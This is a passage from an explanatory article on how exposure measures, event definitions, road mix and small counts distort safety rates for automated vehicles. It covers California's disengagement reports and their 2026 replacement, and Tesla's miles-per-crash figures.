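# How exposure measures, units and event definitions distort safety comparisons between autonomous and learning systems

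## What a safety rate is made of

A safety rate is the number of unwanted events divided by the amount of activity, such as crashes per million miles, injuries per thousand workers or complications per hundred operations. Road engineers have long used such rates to compare junctions, vehicles and drivers. More recently, companies that test or sell automated cars have used them to argue that their systems crash less often than people do. Researchers have calculated similar rates for software that learns by trial and error, such as penalty points per run of a task, and for language models, such as prohibited answers per batch of prompts.

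Every safety rate depends on choices about what to count, what to divide by and what to compare the result with. Two analysts with the same vehicles and the same crashes can rank the vehicles in opposite orders by choosing differently, even if neither makes an arithmetic error. They also can't appeal to a standard definition of safety, since Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020), writing about automated vehicles, found none, either in general or for transportation.

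### The parts of a rate

The event definition is the rule for what counts as an event. The *Highway Safety Manual* (2009), a US reference work for road engineers, defines a crash as a collision of at least one motor vehicle that results in injury or property damage, which excludes a collision between a cyclist and a pedestrian. Some studies of automated cars count any contact, others count police-reportable crashes (those a reasonable person would report to the police, whether or not anyone did), and others count airbag deployments. The same fleet will have many more contacts than airbag deployments, so a crash rate is close to useless without its event definition.

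The denominator of a safety rate is exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened. Wolfe's working definition for road-safety researchers is a measure of how often people are in a given traffic situation, used as the denominator for the number of accidents in that same situation. Both figures must cover the same situation. Dividing crashes on wet roads by miles driven on all roads gives the crash rate for neither wet roads nor all roads.

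Industries use different denominators for their safety rates. *Selecting exposure measures in crash rate prediction for two-lane highway segments* (Qin, Ivan and Ravishanker, 2004) notes that the US Coast Guard divides incidents by the number of workers, which allows comparison with other jobs, while commercial aviation uses flight hours or the number of take-offs or landings. A longer flight adds hours and miles but no extra landing, so an airline with long routes will compare better with other airlines on incidents per mile than on incidents per landing.

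The time window is the period that the count and the exposure both cover. Crash counts fluctuate at random, and the *Highway Safety Manual* warns that a short period is an unreliable guide to the long-term average. But a company may replace its driving software several times in a year, and the rate for the whole year is then an average that includes versions no longer on the road.

The benchmark rate is the rate, usually of human drivers, that analysts set beside the system's own. Dividing one by the other gives the rate ratio:

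rate ratio = (system's events ÷ system's exposure) ÷ (benchmark events ÷ benchmark exposure)

A ratio of 0.32 means a rate 68% lower than the benchmark if both rates use the same event definition and unit of exposure. The choice of benchmark also matters. Goodall (2021) pointed out that any national crash rate includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so a system that only matches the average does worse than a sober, attentive driver.

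The same parts appear outside road traffic. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a template for questions about harm from AI systems. It has slots for the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the countable risk event and the timeframe. They want analysts to fill in all four because a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely the system is used, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If use grows fast enough, the count can rise even while each use becomes safer.

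### Figures without a common unit

Two safety figures are incommensurable when they lack a common unit. Philosophers use the word in several senses, which Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes cardinal scales, which show how much better one thing is than another, from ordinal scales, which show only which is better.

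Safety rates are often hard to compare only because information is missing. Readers can convert between crashes per hour and crashes per mile once a company publishes its average speed. They can roughly convert a rate of contacts into a rate of police-reportable crashes if someone has recorded how many of the contacts met the reporting criteria. Some philosophers take the same view of all values that seem incommensurable, arguing that the options are comparable but people don't know enough to compare them. That view is plainly right for many safety figures, and publishing more data would solve the problem.

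More data can't determine how much property damage is equivalent to an injury. The *Highway Safety Manual* uses the five-level KABCO severity scale, which runs from K (fatal) through A (incapacitating injury), B (evident but not incapacitating injury) and C (possible injury) to O (property damage only). The scale is ordinal, so it ranks a death above a broken leg without specifying how much worse it is. It also classifies each crash by its worst injury, so a crash that kills one person and a crash that kills four are in the same category.

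Suppose that per million miles, system X has 2 injury crashes and 40 dented bumpers, and system Y has 4 injury crashes and 10 dented bumpers. X is safer if one injury crash is worse than 15 dented bumpers, and Y is safer if it is less bad. The crash counts can't settle which is worse, because that depends on a judgement about what matters. Most people would find this judgement easy, but they would start to disagree if the numbers changed a little or if "injury" became "possible injury". Analysts can avoid the judgement only when one system does better at every level of severity. Otherwise they can report each level separately and let readers weigh them, or they can choose weights, which they should publish.

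### A change of denominator that reverses the ranking

The choice of denominator can greatly affect a safety comparison, even when everyone agrees about the crashes. In an invented example, fleet A and fleet B have each had ten crashes under the same event definition.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Miles | 5 million | 10 million |
| Hours | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 1 |
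| Crashes per million hours | 20 | 40 |

Fleet B is twice as safe as fleet A per mile but only half as safe per hour, because A averages 10 miles an hour, as a delivery vehicle in a crowded centre might, and B averages 40. A rate per hour is the rate per mile times the average speed, so B's fourfold speed outweighs its twofold safety advantage per mile. The ranking flips whenever the ratio of the faster fleet's speed to the slower fleet's is larger than the faster fleet's safety advantage per mile.

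The right rate depends on the decision. The rate per mile is best for a passenger with a fixed journey, while the rate per hour is more useful to a city council about to allow a fixed number of vehicles to operate for twelve hours a day. A company writing a press release may choose whichever rate makes it look safer, since both can be calculated from the same data.

Sometimes even the purpose of a comparison does not determine which denominator to use. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, retells a case from the road-safety engineer Ezra Hauer about crashes between cars turning left and oncoming traffic. Engineers can give the turning cars their protected green arrow before the general green or after it. The arrow-last arrangement has the lower crash rate if the denominator is the number of left-turning cars. The two arrangements have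 the same rate if it is the sum of turning and oncoming cars, and arrow-first has the lower rate if it is the product of the two flows. All three denominators are reasonable measures of the opportunity for a crash, and Elvik comments that it is not obvious which of them, if any, is correct.

### Road mix

A comparison between two fleets can mislead even when both use the same event definition and the same denominator, because the risk of driving a mile on an empty motorway differs from that of driving a mile through a city centre. In a second invented example, an automated system and a group of human drivers each cover 100 million miles.

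| | Highway miles | Crashes per million, highway | City miles | Crashes per million, city | Crashes per million, all roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 90 million | 0.5 | 10 million | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Human drivers | 40 million | 0.4 | 60 million | 2.5 | 1.66 |

The system has 25% more crashes per mile than the humans on highways and 20% more in cities. Yet it has only 75 crashes in total (45 on highways and 30 in cities), while the humans have 166 (16 on highways and 150 in cities). A press release could truthfully report 55% fewer crashes per mile. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs entirely because the system did nine-tenths of its driving on highways, where crashes are rarer.

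Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates. The US National Center for Health Statistics, NCHS (1995), illustrates it with two imaginary communities. Community B has higher death rates than community A at every age but a lower total death rate, because 60% of A is 65 or older, compared with only 10% of B. The remedy, which dates from the nineteenth century, is direct standardization, in which the analyst applies each group's own rates to one shared population. Applying the system's crash rates to the human drivers' mix of roads gives 20 highway crashes and 180 city crashes, or 2.00 per million miles, compared with 1.66 for the humans. This raises the rate ratio from 0.45 to 1.20.

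Analysts can standardize only for differences that somebody has recorded. Goodall (2021), in *A Methodology for Normalizing Safety Statistics of Partially Automated Vehicles*, adjusted one manufacturer's crash rates for road type and driver demographics. Weather, time of day and vehicle age could also affect crash rates, but an analyst cannot adjust for weather without mileage broken down by weather.

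### Why crashes need not rise in proportion to exposure

Dividing crashes by miles is meant to make a busy road comparable with a quiet one, or a taxi with a car driven only on Sundays. This works only if doubling the exposure doubles the crashes. Hauer (1995), in *On exposure and accident rate*, argued that this is seldom true. He called the relationship between exposure and the number of accidents in a period the safety performance function, and observed that it is rarely a straight line. When it curves, the same road has different accident rates depending on how heavily it is used, even if the road itself hasn't changed.

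Qin and colleagues explain the point using a graph with traffic volume on the horizontal axis and crashes on the vertical axis. The crash rate at any volume is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve at that point. If the curve flattens as traffic grows, that slope falls, so a busier year has more crashes but a lower crash rate. An engineer would then be wrong to credit the lower rate to last year's new road markings, because it came from the increase in traffic.

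They then estimated how far crashes on real roads depart from being proportional to traffic, using data on about 29,800 segments of two-lane rural highway in Michigan for each year from 1994 to 1997. In their model, crashes vary with traffic volume raised to a power, and a power of 1 would mean that crashes rise in proportion to traffic. For single-vehicle crashes, they found a power of about 0.4. At that value, doubling the traffic raises the number of crashes by only 32% and cuts the rate per vehicle by 34%. Crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction instead increase faster than traffic does, perhaps because cars follow each other more closely. A single rate for "all crashes" therefore combines types of crash that respond differently to traffic volume.

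The same bend is very large among drivers. Elvik cites a 2002 study in which Hakamies-Blomqvist and colleagues looked at drivers aged 26 to 40. Those who averaged 1,272 kilometres a year had 72.4 accidents per million kilometres, those who averaged 8,497 had 14.7, and those who averaged 25,536 had 5.8. By this measure, the group that drove least was more than twelve times as dangerous as the group that drove most, yet it had the fewest accidents per driver, about 0.09 a year against 0.15.

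Road mix is again part of the explanation. Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, noted that low-mileage drivers tend to drive on congested city streets, while high-mileage drivers cover most of their miles on freeways, where driving is simpler. Elvik puts more emphasis on practice: people who often meet a traffic situation get better at handling it. Janke's explanation applies unchanged to automated cars, but Elvik's applies less easily, because a fleet running the same software does not gain practice one vehicle at a time. Elvik acknowledged that his account, which refers to demands on human cognition, might have to change if fully automated driving arrived.

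Elvik prefers to replace miles with counts of the situations in which a crash could occur, such as overtakings, lane changes or encounters with oncoming cars. On a two-way road, ten times the traffic produces a hundred times as many encounters. If multi-vehicle accidents grow with traffic to the power 1.1, as one estimate suggests, the accident rate per vehicle rises by about a quarter while the rate per encounter falls by 87%. The choice of denominator therefore determines whether the road appears more dangerous or much less dangerous. Counting situations is still better in principle, and automated cars could supply the counts because they log what their sensors detect. Miles remain the usual denominator because most fleets and governments already have mileage data.

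### Small counts and counts of zero

Serious crashes are rare, so a young fleet may have had only a few, or none. Analysts usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number of events for a given exposure, the probability of exactly x events is λ^x · e^(−λ) / x!. After observing x events, an analyst can calculate a confidence interval, which is the range of λ values that would make that count unsurprising.

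The US public health agency, the CDC (2024), treats deaths this way and uses the square root of the count as the standard error. For counts below 100, the CDC provides a table of exact multipliers for the 95% limits. For 10 events, the multipliers are 0.4795 and 1.839, so the interval is 4.8 to 18.4. The intervals for other counts in the table are as follows.

| Events observed | Lower 95% limit | Upper 95% limit |
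|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 30.9 |
| 50 | 37.1 | 65.9 |

With so few crashes, the two invented fleets are harder to tell apart. Fleet A's 2 crashes per million miles could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 0.96 to 3.7, and fleet B's 1 per million could reflect one from 0.48 to 1.8. If their true rates per mile were equal, A would still have ten or more of the twenty crashes about 9% of the time by chance. It would be better to wait for more data before debating whether to compare the fleets by miles or hours.

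*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a shortcut for a count of zero, addressed to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is 3/n. The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no events when λ are expected, e^(−λ), which equals 0.05 when λ is very nearly 3. A University of York teaching note uses the stricter two-sided version, with a probability of 0.025, which raises the 3 to about 3.7.

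Zero deaths in 10 million miles therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that a fleet's death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers in the United States is a little over one, so this is a very weak claim. Showing a rate below one per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a death.

These formulas also assume that events are independent, but cars that share software can share a fault, and one bad update may cause a cluster of crashes in a week. The Poisson interval is then too narrow.

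### Driver assistance and driverless operation

To interpret a crash rate, readers need to know whose driving it measures. The usual terms come from SAE International, an engineering society that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. A Level 4 driverless system needs no human in the driver's seat within set conditions, such as a particular city. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), for example, studied Waymo's Level 4 ride-hailing cars on trips with no human driver in the vehicle or at a remote station. Product names are a poor guide to the level. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar complain that labels like "autopilot" and "chauffeur" often don't make clear what a system can and cannot do.

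A driver-assistance system's safety record reflects the combined performance of the software and the supervising human. An alert driver catches some of the software's errors before they cause crashes, but a driver who has stopped paying attention may do worse than one with no assistance. The driver also decides when to switch the system on and may well prefer highways and good weather, which brings back the problem of road mix. The record therefore can't be used to determine how the software would perform alone. Because a driverless car has no supervising driver, "crashes per million miles" measures something different for the two kinds of system, even when the event definition and the denominator match.

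### Lagging and leading measures

Crashes, injuries and deaths are lagging measures, which record harm after it has happened. Leading measures record earlier events that ought to correlate with harm, such as hard braking, near misses and disengagements (switches from automated to manual driving during testing). The research organisation RAND applied this distinction to automated cars in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a report by Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), RAND asked that any measure be valid, feasible, reliable and hard to manipulate.

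Leading measures are attractive because events such as near misses are far more common than crashes. Most situations that could lead to a crash end harmlessly because someone slows down or changes lane in time. A fleet can therefore record a few hundred near misses while its crash count is still in single figures, and the larger count gives a narrower interval relative to the rate, as in the Poisson table. The UK transport laboratory TRL concluded in *Outcome Reporting* that no single measure from traffic statistics is sufficient and that regulators need both leading and lagging indicators.

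A narrow interval around the rate of a leading measure such as hard braking is of little use if that measure has no stable relationship with injuries, and establishing the relationship requires crash data that a young fleet lacks. Leading measures also tend to fail RAND's test of being hard to manipulate. Deaths are difficult to hide, but a company can record fewer disengagements without changing its software by telling its test drivers to take over less readily.

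## Disengagement reports in California, 2014 to 2026

From 2014 to 2026, companies that tested automated cars on California's public roads had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The legislature had allowed such testing in 2012, and the first rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the history attached to the California Code of Regulations' *Definitions*. Each company listed its disengagements and the miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode. Journalists and campaigners divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies by the result. The department warned against such comparisons and abolished the reports in April 2026.

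### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode, either after a detected failure of the technology or because safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For a car with no driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. Routine deactivations, such as a test driver taking the wheel to park for lunch, did not have to be reported.

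Companies had to decide for themselves what counted as a failure. A dead sensor clearly does, but a car that hesitates too long at a junction may be working as its engineers intended. Companies also had to decide whether safety had required a takeover, which depends on what would have happened without one. A driver who brakes for a cyclist can't know whether the software was about to brake too. The word "immediate" was also open to interpretation. If a driver takes over 200 metres before some roadworks because the car handled them badly the day before, companies might disagree about whether that was a safety takeover or planning.

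The reports covered the twelve months to 30 November. For each disengagement, a company gave the type of road, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. It also gave the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month, but the rule did not require miles by type of road. A company might report 30 disengagements on city streets and 5 on freeways, but readers could not calculate a rate for either. They also could not standardize two companies' figures to the same mix of roads.

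The reports excluded much automated driving. They left out simulation, private roads, other states and any system below SAE Level 3, as the California DMV explained in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also left out commercial service under a deployment permit, and this gap grew large. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to a California State Assembly hearing paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Its disengagement figure for 2025 is based on 3.3 million test miles.

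### How the reports became a league table

The rule required companies to report their number of disengagements and miles driven, but not the ratio between them. Once the department published both figures for every company, anyone could easily calculate miles per disengagement. This measure inverts the usual safety rate by dividing exposure by events, so a higher figure looks better.

Companies drove about 500,000 autonomous miles in the 2017 reporting period, 2.05 million in the 2018 period and nearly 2.9 million in 2019. The California DMV (2019) received 48 reports for the 2018 period. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, gave the 2019 results for the best-known companies. Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise, which General Motors backed, averaged 12,221. Zoox, then a startup, averaged about 1,700, roughly the same as in 2018, and Apple averaged 118.

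Apple's cars averaged about one mile between disengagements in 2018. Cruise's 2019 average was 134% higher than the year before, which puts its 2018 average at about 5,200 miles. On these numbers, Cruise's cars went some 5,000 times as far between disengagements as Apple's in 2018, but only about 100 times as far in 2019. Apple's software may have improved a good deal, but a hundredfold improvement in a year is hard to believe, especially since Apple also cut its test mileage sharply. A change in where Apple tested, or in what it counted, could have produced much of the increase.

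Miles per disengagement is also undefined when a company reports no disengagements. Tesla reported one autonomous journey in 2019, a 12-mile trip around its Palo Alto headquarters with no disengagements. By the rule of three for counts of zero, those 12 miles are compatible with a rate as high as one disengagement every 4 miles.

The rankings continued until the reports ended. Consumer Watchdog, a California campaign group, compared three companies' results for 2025 in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The intervals in the last column are calculated by treating the disengagements as Poisson counts.

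| Company | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,700 to 22,600 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 740 |

The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the order of the three companies. But the intervals account only for random variation in the counts, not for any differences in what the companies counted or which roads they drove on.

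The table probably also leaves out all driverless testing. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles that year, of which 4.2 million were driverless by the State Assembly's count. The remaining 4.8 million or so, driven with a test driver aboard, are close to the three companies' total of 4.7 million.

### Why the figures misled

Location had a large effect on disengagement rates. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, among hills, cable cars and dense traffic. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also tested in suburbs such as Mountain View or on freeways, where drivers usually intervene less. Waymo's lead over Cruise in 2019 was only 8%, which a difference in roads could easily explain. A hypothetical fleet that disengages once every 8,000 miles in the city and once every 40,000 miles in the suburbs, and splits its miles equally between them, would average 13,333 miles per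 disengagement. It would rank above Cruise, which averaged 12,221, despite disengaging much more often than Cruise on city streets.

Disengagement counts also depended on how cautious the test drivers were. The same software produces more disengagements if a company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt. It also produces more with nervous beginners than with experienced drivers who know what the car can handle, so a company's figure may improve as its beginners relax.

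Companies also had to choose which takeovers to classify as safety-related. Suppose a company's drivers take over 1,000 times in 100,000 miles, and reviewers judge 100 of these takeovers necessary for safety. The company has 1,000 miles per disengagement if it reports only those 100, and 100 miles if it reports every takeover as a precaution. A rival could instead reduce its count by replaying each takeover in simulation and dropping those in which the simulated car avoids a crash. Readers could not correct for such practices using the reports, because each company listed only the events it had decided to count.

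The incentive not to intervene is more worrying, because it could cause crashes as well as distort the figures. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora and a former head of Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that ranking companies this way creates an "odd incentive", since drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to act. Takeovers are the main protection against crashes during testing, but when they count as failures, a company's figure improves if a driver waits another second and nothing goes wrong. No one has published a count of how often drivers waited like this.

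### The companies' case and the case for the reports

The companies' public criticism of the metric grew even as some of them ranked well. Waymo, with one of the highest figures for 2019, said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system and did not distinguish it from its competitors. Kyle Vogt, the founder and chief technology officer of Cruise, called the report "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". He also called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. These objections carry some weight because neither company had a bad result to excuse.

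Their alternatives would have left outsiders with less information. Vogt proposed reviewing large volumes of raw video, and Urmson wanted regular conversations between the developers and the state and federal agencies. Aurora was already moving its effort away from public roads. Only 13,429 of its 39,729 test miles in 2019 were autonomous, and it ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day. An engineer may well learn more from video reviews and simulations than from a count of takeovers. But the company holds that data and chooses what to show, whereas the law required every developer to file disengagement reports in the same form by the same deadline.

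The best argument for California's disengagement reports was that, according to Claims Journal, they were the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. Arizona and Florida had become centres for testing partly because they required no such disclosure. A company that complained its disengagements lacked context could supply that context itself. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in automated driving, accepted some of the companies' objections but found others "disingenuous". In his view, the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement, although the rule required them to.

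Consumer Watchdog used the reports to warn about Nuro, which was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber. Nuro drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements in 2024, or 2,044 miles per disengagement. In 2025 it drove fewer miles and had 244 disengagements, so the figure fell to 646. The group called Nuro's results unsuccessful and its mileage far too small. Chance can't explain a threefold change with counts this large, but a new vehicle, harder streets or more cautious drivers could produce the same fall as worse software, and the totals don't show which was the cause. The fall was a good reason to question Nuro and read its written accounts of the 244 disengagements, but it doesn't show on its own that Nuro's cars had become more dangerous.

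Consumer Watchdog also quoted RAND's estimate that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions. By that standard, Nuro's 157,561 miles and the 3.3 million test miles behind Waymo's much better figure were both far too few.

The department took neither side for most of this period. It published the figures every year, and in 2019 it said they were "not intended to compare one company with another". A spokesman repeated the point the next year, noting that permit holders tested in different places, under different conditions and with different aims. The 2026 release has a similar disclaimer.

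### The repeal of April 2026

The California DMV's draft rules of April 2025 kept disengagement reporting. Applicants for driverless testing permits would have had to list every disengagement from the previous year, with its causes and the measures taken to fix them (*Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2025). Manufacturers opposed this and argued that other metrics were more closely connected with safety. By December the department had replaced disengagements with a new category of system failure, citing these comments (*Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, 2025). It announced the final rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

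The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it had removed the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly when a test driver is aboard. It said the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

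The text of the old rule covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required, which excluded routine takeovers. The department's descriptions of the rule varied. In 2019 it wrote of a detected failure or a safety driver who "needs to take control". In February 2026 it wrote of a driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern", which could include almost anything. Two months later it described the old rule as having covered every deactivation, which is broader than the rule's text.

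A company that followed the text would have left out its routine takeovers, while one that followed the department's later description would have included them. In the invented example above, that difference alone changes the result from 1,000 miles per disengagement to 100. The regulator's uncertainty about its own definition is a stronger argument against the league table than anything Urmson or Vogt said, because two companies with the same cars, roads and drivers could have reported very different figures in good faith.

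The inclusion of routine takeovers is a weaker argument for abolishing the reports. If there were too many in the data, the department could have enforced the existing text or added examples of what to leave out. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive made a similar suggestion in 2020 when he asked policymakers to specify when a safety driver should take control. But clearer wording would not have accounted for differences in road mix or driver caution. Those problems justified ending the rankings, but they also apply to the new measures.

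### The replacement measures

The new rules replace the annual count with monthly reports of miles driven and three kinds of event. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines these events for testing permits.

| Measure | Where it applies | What a company must report |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | Testing with a driver | Each time a test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis |
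| Immobilization | Driverless testing | Each stop in an active travel lane after which the car cannot continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely |
| Hard braking | Testing in autonomous mode, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | Each time the system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least 0.5 seconds |
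| Vehicle miles traveled | All testing on public roads | Each car's miles in autonomous mode, separately for testing with and without a driver |

According to the State Assembly's paper, all the new reports except those on braking also cover commercial service. The disengagement reports left out commercial service, and so most of Waymo's driving. The new reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day they were adopted. The last disengagement reports cover testing through November 2025, so testing in the months between seems to fall into neither series. Even without that gap, the change of definition would prevent anyone from following a company's progress from one series to the next.

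A system failure is a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that keeps the system from doing its share of the "dynamic driving task" reliably and for a sustained period. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. Failures include cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". Companies must report the time, coordinates and cause of every failure, even when a simulation predicts that the car would have avoided a crash.

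This removes one judgement, but the company must still decide whether there was a malfunction, whether it made the driving unreliable, and whether the test driver took over in response to it. For example, a car with working sensors and no error messages might misjudge a gap and start to turn in front of a lorry, so that the test driver has to grab the wheel. Under the old rule this was clearly a disengagement, since safety required the takeover. Under the new one, a company might argue that the software made a poor decision but did not malfunction. The list of causes that companies choose from includes the actions of other road users, which suggests that the department intends a broader reading, and "degraded" performance could be stretched to cover a bad turn. If companies adopt the narrow reading, though, the new count will miss some of the most dangerous events that the old one included.

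Stalled driverless cars have blocked traffic and emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and the State Assembly's paper says the department knew of such incidents only through social media and news reports. The new immobilization reports must state how long each car was stuck and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. They also record whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres, which would help identify the clusters that a shared software fault can cause.

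A stationary car is easier to recognize than a near miss, but whether it counts as an immobilization depends on how it gets moving again. The California DMV distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes from a distance, from a remote assistant, who only gives the system advice or a new goal. If a car blocks a lane for twenty minutes and then leaves on an assistant's advice, the delay seems not to count, because nobody retrieved or drove the car. The same delay counts if a remote driver ends it. The reporting form makes this less clear by listing a command from a remote assistant among the ways to remove a car. When traffic signals went out during a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on San Francisco's roads. The Assembly's paper uses this as an example of immobilization, but adds that the cars eventually completed their trips. On a literal reading of the definition, many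 of those stops might never appear in the new data.

The hard-braking rule leaves little to the company's judgment, because the car's instruments can measure whether braking qualifies. To qualify, a car must decelerate at about half the acceleration of gravity and lose about 7 miles an hour. Braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared for half a second removes only 2.5 metres per second (about 5.6 miles an hour), so a car must brake slightly harder or longer to reach the threshold. The California DMV set these limits, and confined the rule to faster roads, to avoid collecting what it called "benign safety maneuvers".

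Hard braking is still difficult to interpret. It may save a pedestrian, or the car may brake for nothing and cause a rear-end collision. Federal investigators examined Cruise's braking after several rear-end collisions and closed the case in August 2024, after a software recall. The new reports include a field for the object that triggered each event, with "no recognized object" as one option, which should help to separate these cases. Test drivers can also lower the count, because the rule covers braking by the automated system and a cautious driver may take over before the system brakes hard.

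The reported mileage is meant to be the denominator for event rates, but it fits hard braking poorly. Companies report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more, but they report a combined mileage for all public roads. Suppose two fleets each brake hard once per 1,000 miles on the faster roads. A fleet that does 80% of its driving there will show one event per 1,250 miles, and a fleet that does 20% will show one per 5,000. The second fleet looks four times as good because it drives mostly on streets where hard braking isn't reported. Each event now comes with coordinates, so analysts can work out what type of road it happened on, but they still have no mileage by road type, which was the main defect of the old reports.

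Companies may also mark parts of what they submit as confidential business information, with a justification, and the public may then receive only the redacted version. From July 2026, police officers who see an automated car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the department. This new source of data doesn't rely on the company's judgement, but the number of notices will depend on how many officers are watching.

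The rules set no maximum rate for any of these events. To apply for a driverless testing permit, the maker of an ordinary car must complete 50,000 autonomous test miles with a driver aboard and submit the results. The department then judges whether they are good enough. Even having no failures over that distance would show, at 95% confidence, only that failures happen less than once every 16,700 miles on average.

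### Miles per intervention after the repeal

The repeal removed the word "disengagement" from California's reports, but companies can still be ranked against one another. Each company will still report its mileage and number of system failures to the department, and anyone who obtains both figures can calculate miles per system failure. The company that defines a malfunction most narrowly will have an advantage in that ranking.

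Similar ratios are used for driver-assistance systems, which California's reports never covered. Crowd-sourced trackers collect Tesla owners' records of how far they drove between interventions, and Chinese carmakers quote miles per intervention when promoting their systems. These figures can be useful to an owner who drives the same commute before and after a software update and intervenes by the same standard each time. Comparisons between brands are much less reliable. Trackers rely on volunteers who choose when to switch the system on, and one may intervene at a clumsy lane change that another would tolerate. A carmaker can choose its routes, its drivers and whether to count every touch of the wheel or only the interventions it believes prevented a crash.

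## Miles per crash in carmakers' own reports, 2016 to 2026

Since 2018 Tesla has published the average distance its cars travel between crashes. As with miles per disengagement, a higher number looks better. The figure covers customers' cars, which together drive far more than any test fleet. In 2016 RAND showed why a safety claim may need so many miles.

### The distance needed to measure deaths

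In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far automated cars must drive to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show this at 95% confidence. Goodall cites the result as 100 cars driving continuously for 12.5 years, which implies an average speed of 25 miles an hour.

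One death during testing raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A test fleet's software would have changed many times before the fleet had driven that far.

A carmaker with paying customers can reach 275 million miles much sooner. Tesla's main driver-assistance product is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system for highways and city streets. In early 2026, owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day with it, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). At that pace, they cover 275 million miles in two weeks.

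But a human supervised the software during those miles, so they don't measure how it would perform alone. Tesla publishes no death rate for them. It counts crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, and reports about one per 5.3 million miles. At that rate, 275 million miles would include roughly 52. That is enough to estimate the rate of these crashes fairly precisely, but it doesn't answer RAND's question about deaths.

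### Tesla's quarterly reports, 2018 to 2025

Tesla's early reports covered Autopilot, an older Level 2 system meant mainly for highways. InsideEVs gives the figures for three of the quarters below, and Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives those for the last.

| Quarter | Miles per crash with Autopilot | Miles per crash without Autopilot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 3.35 million | 1.92 million | 1.7 |
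| Q1 2024 | 7.63 million | 955,000 | 8.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 7.44 million | 1.51 million | 4.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 6.36 million | 993,000 | 6.4 |

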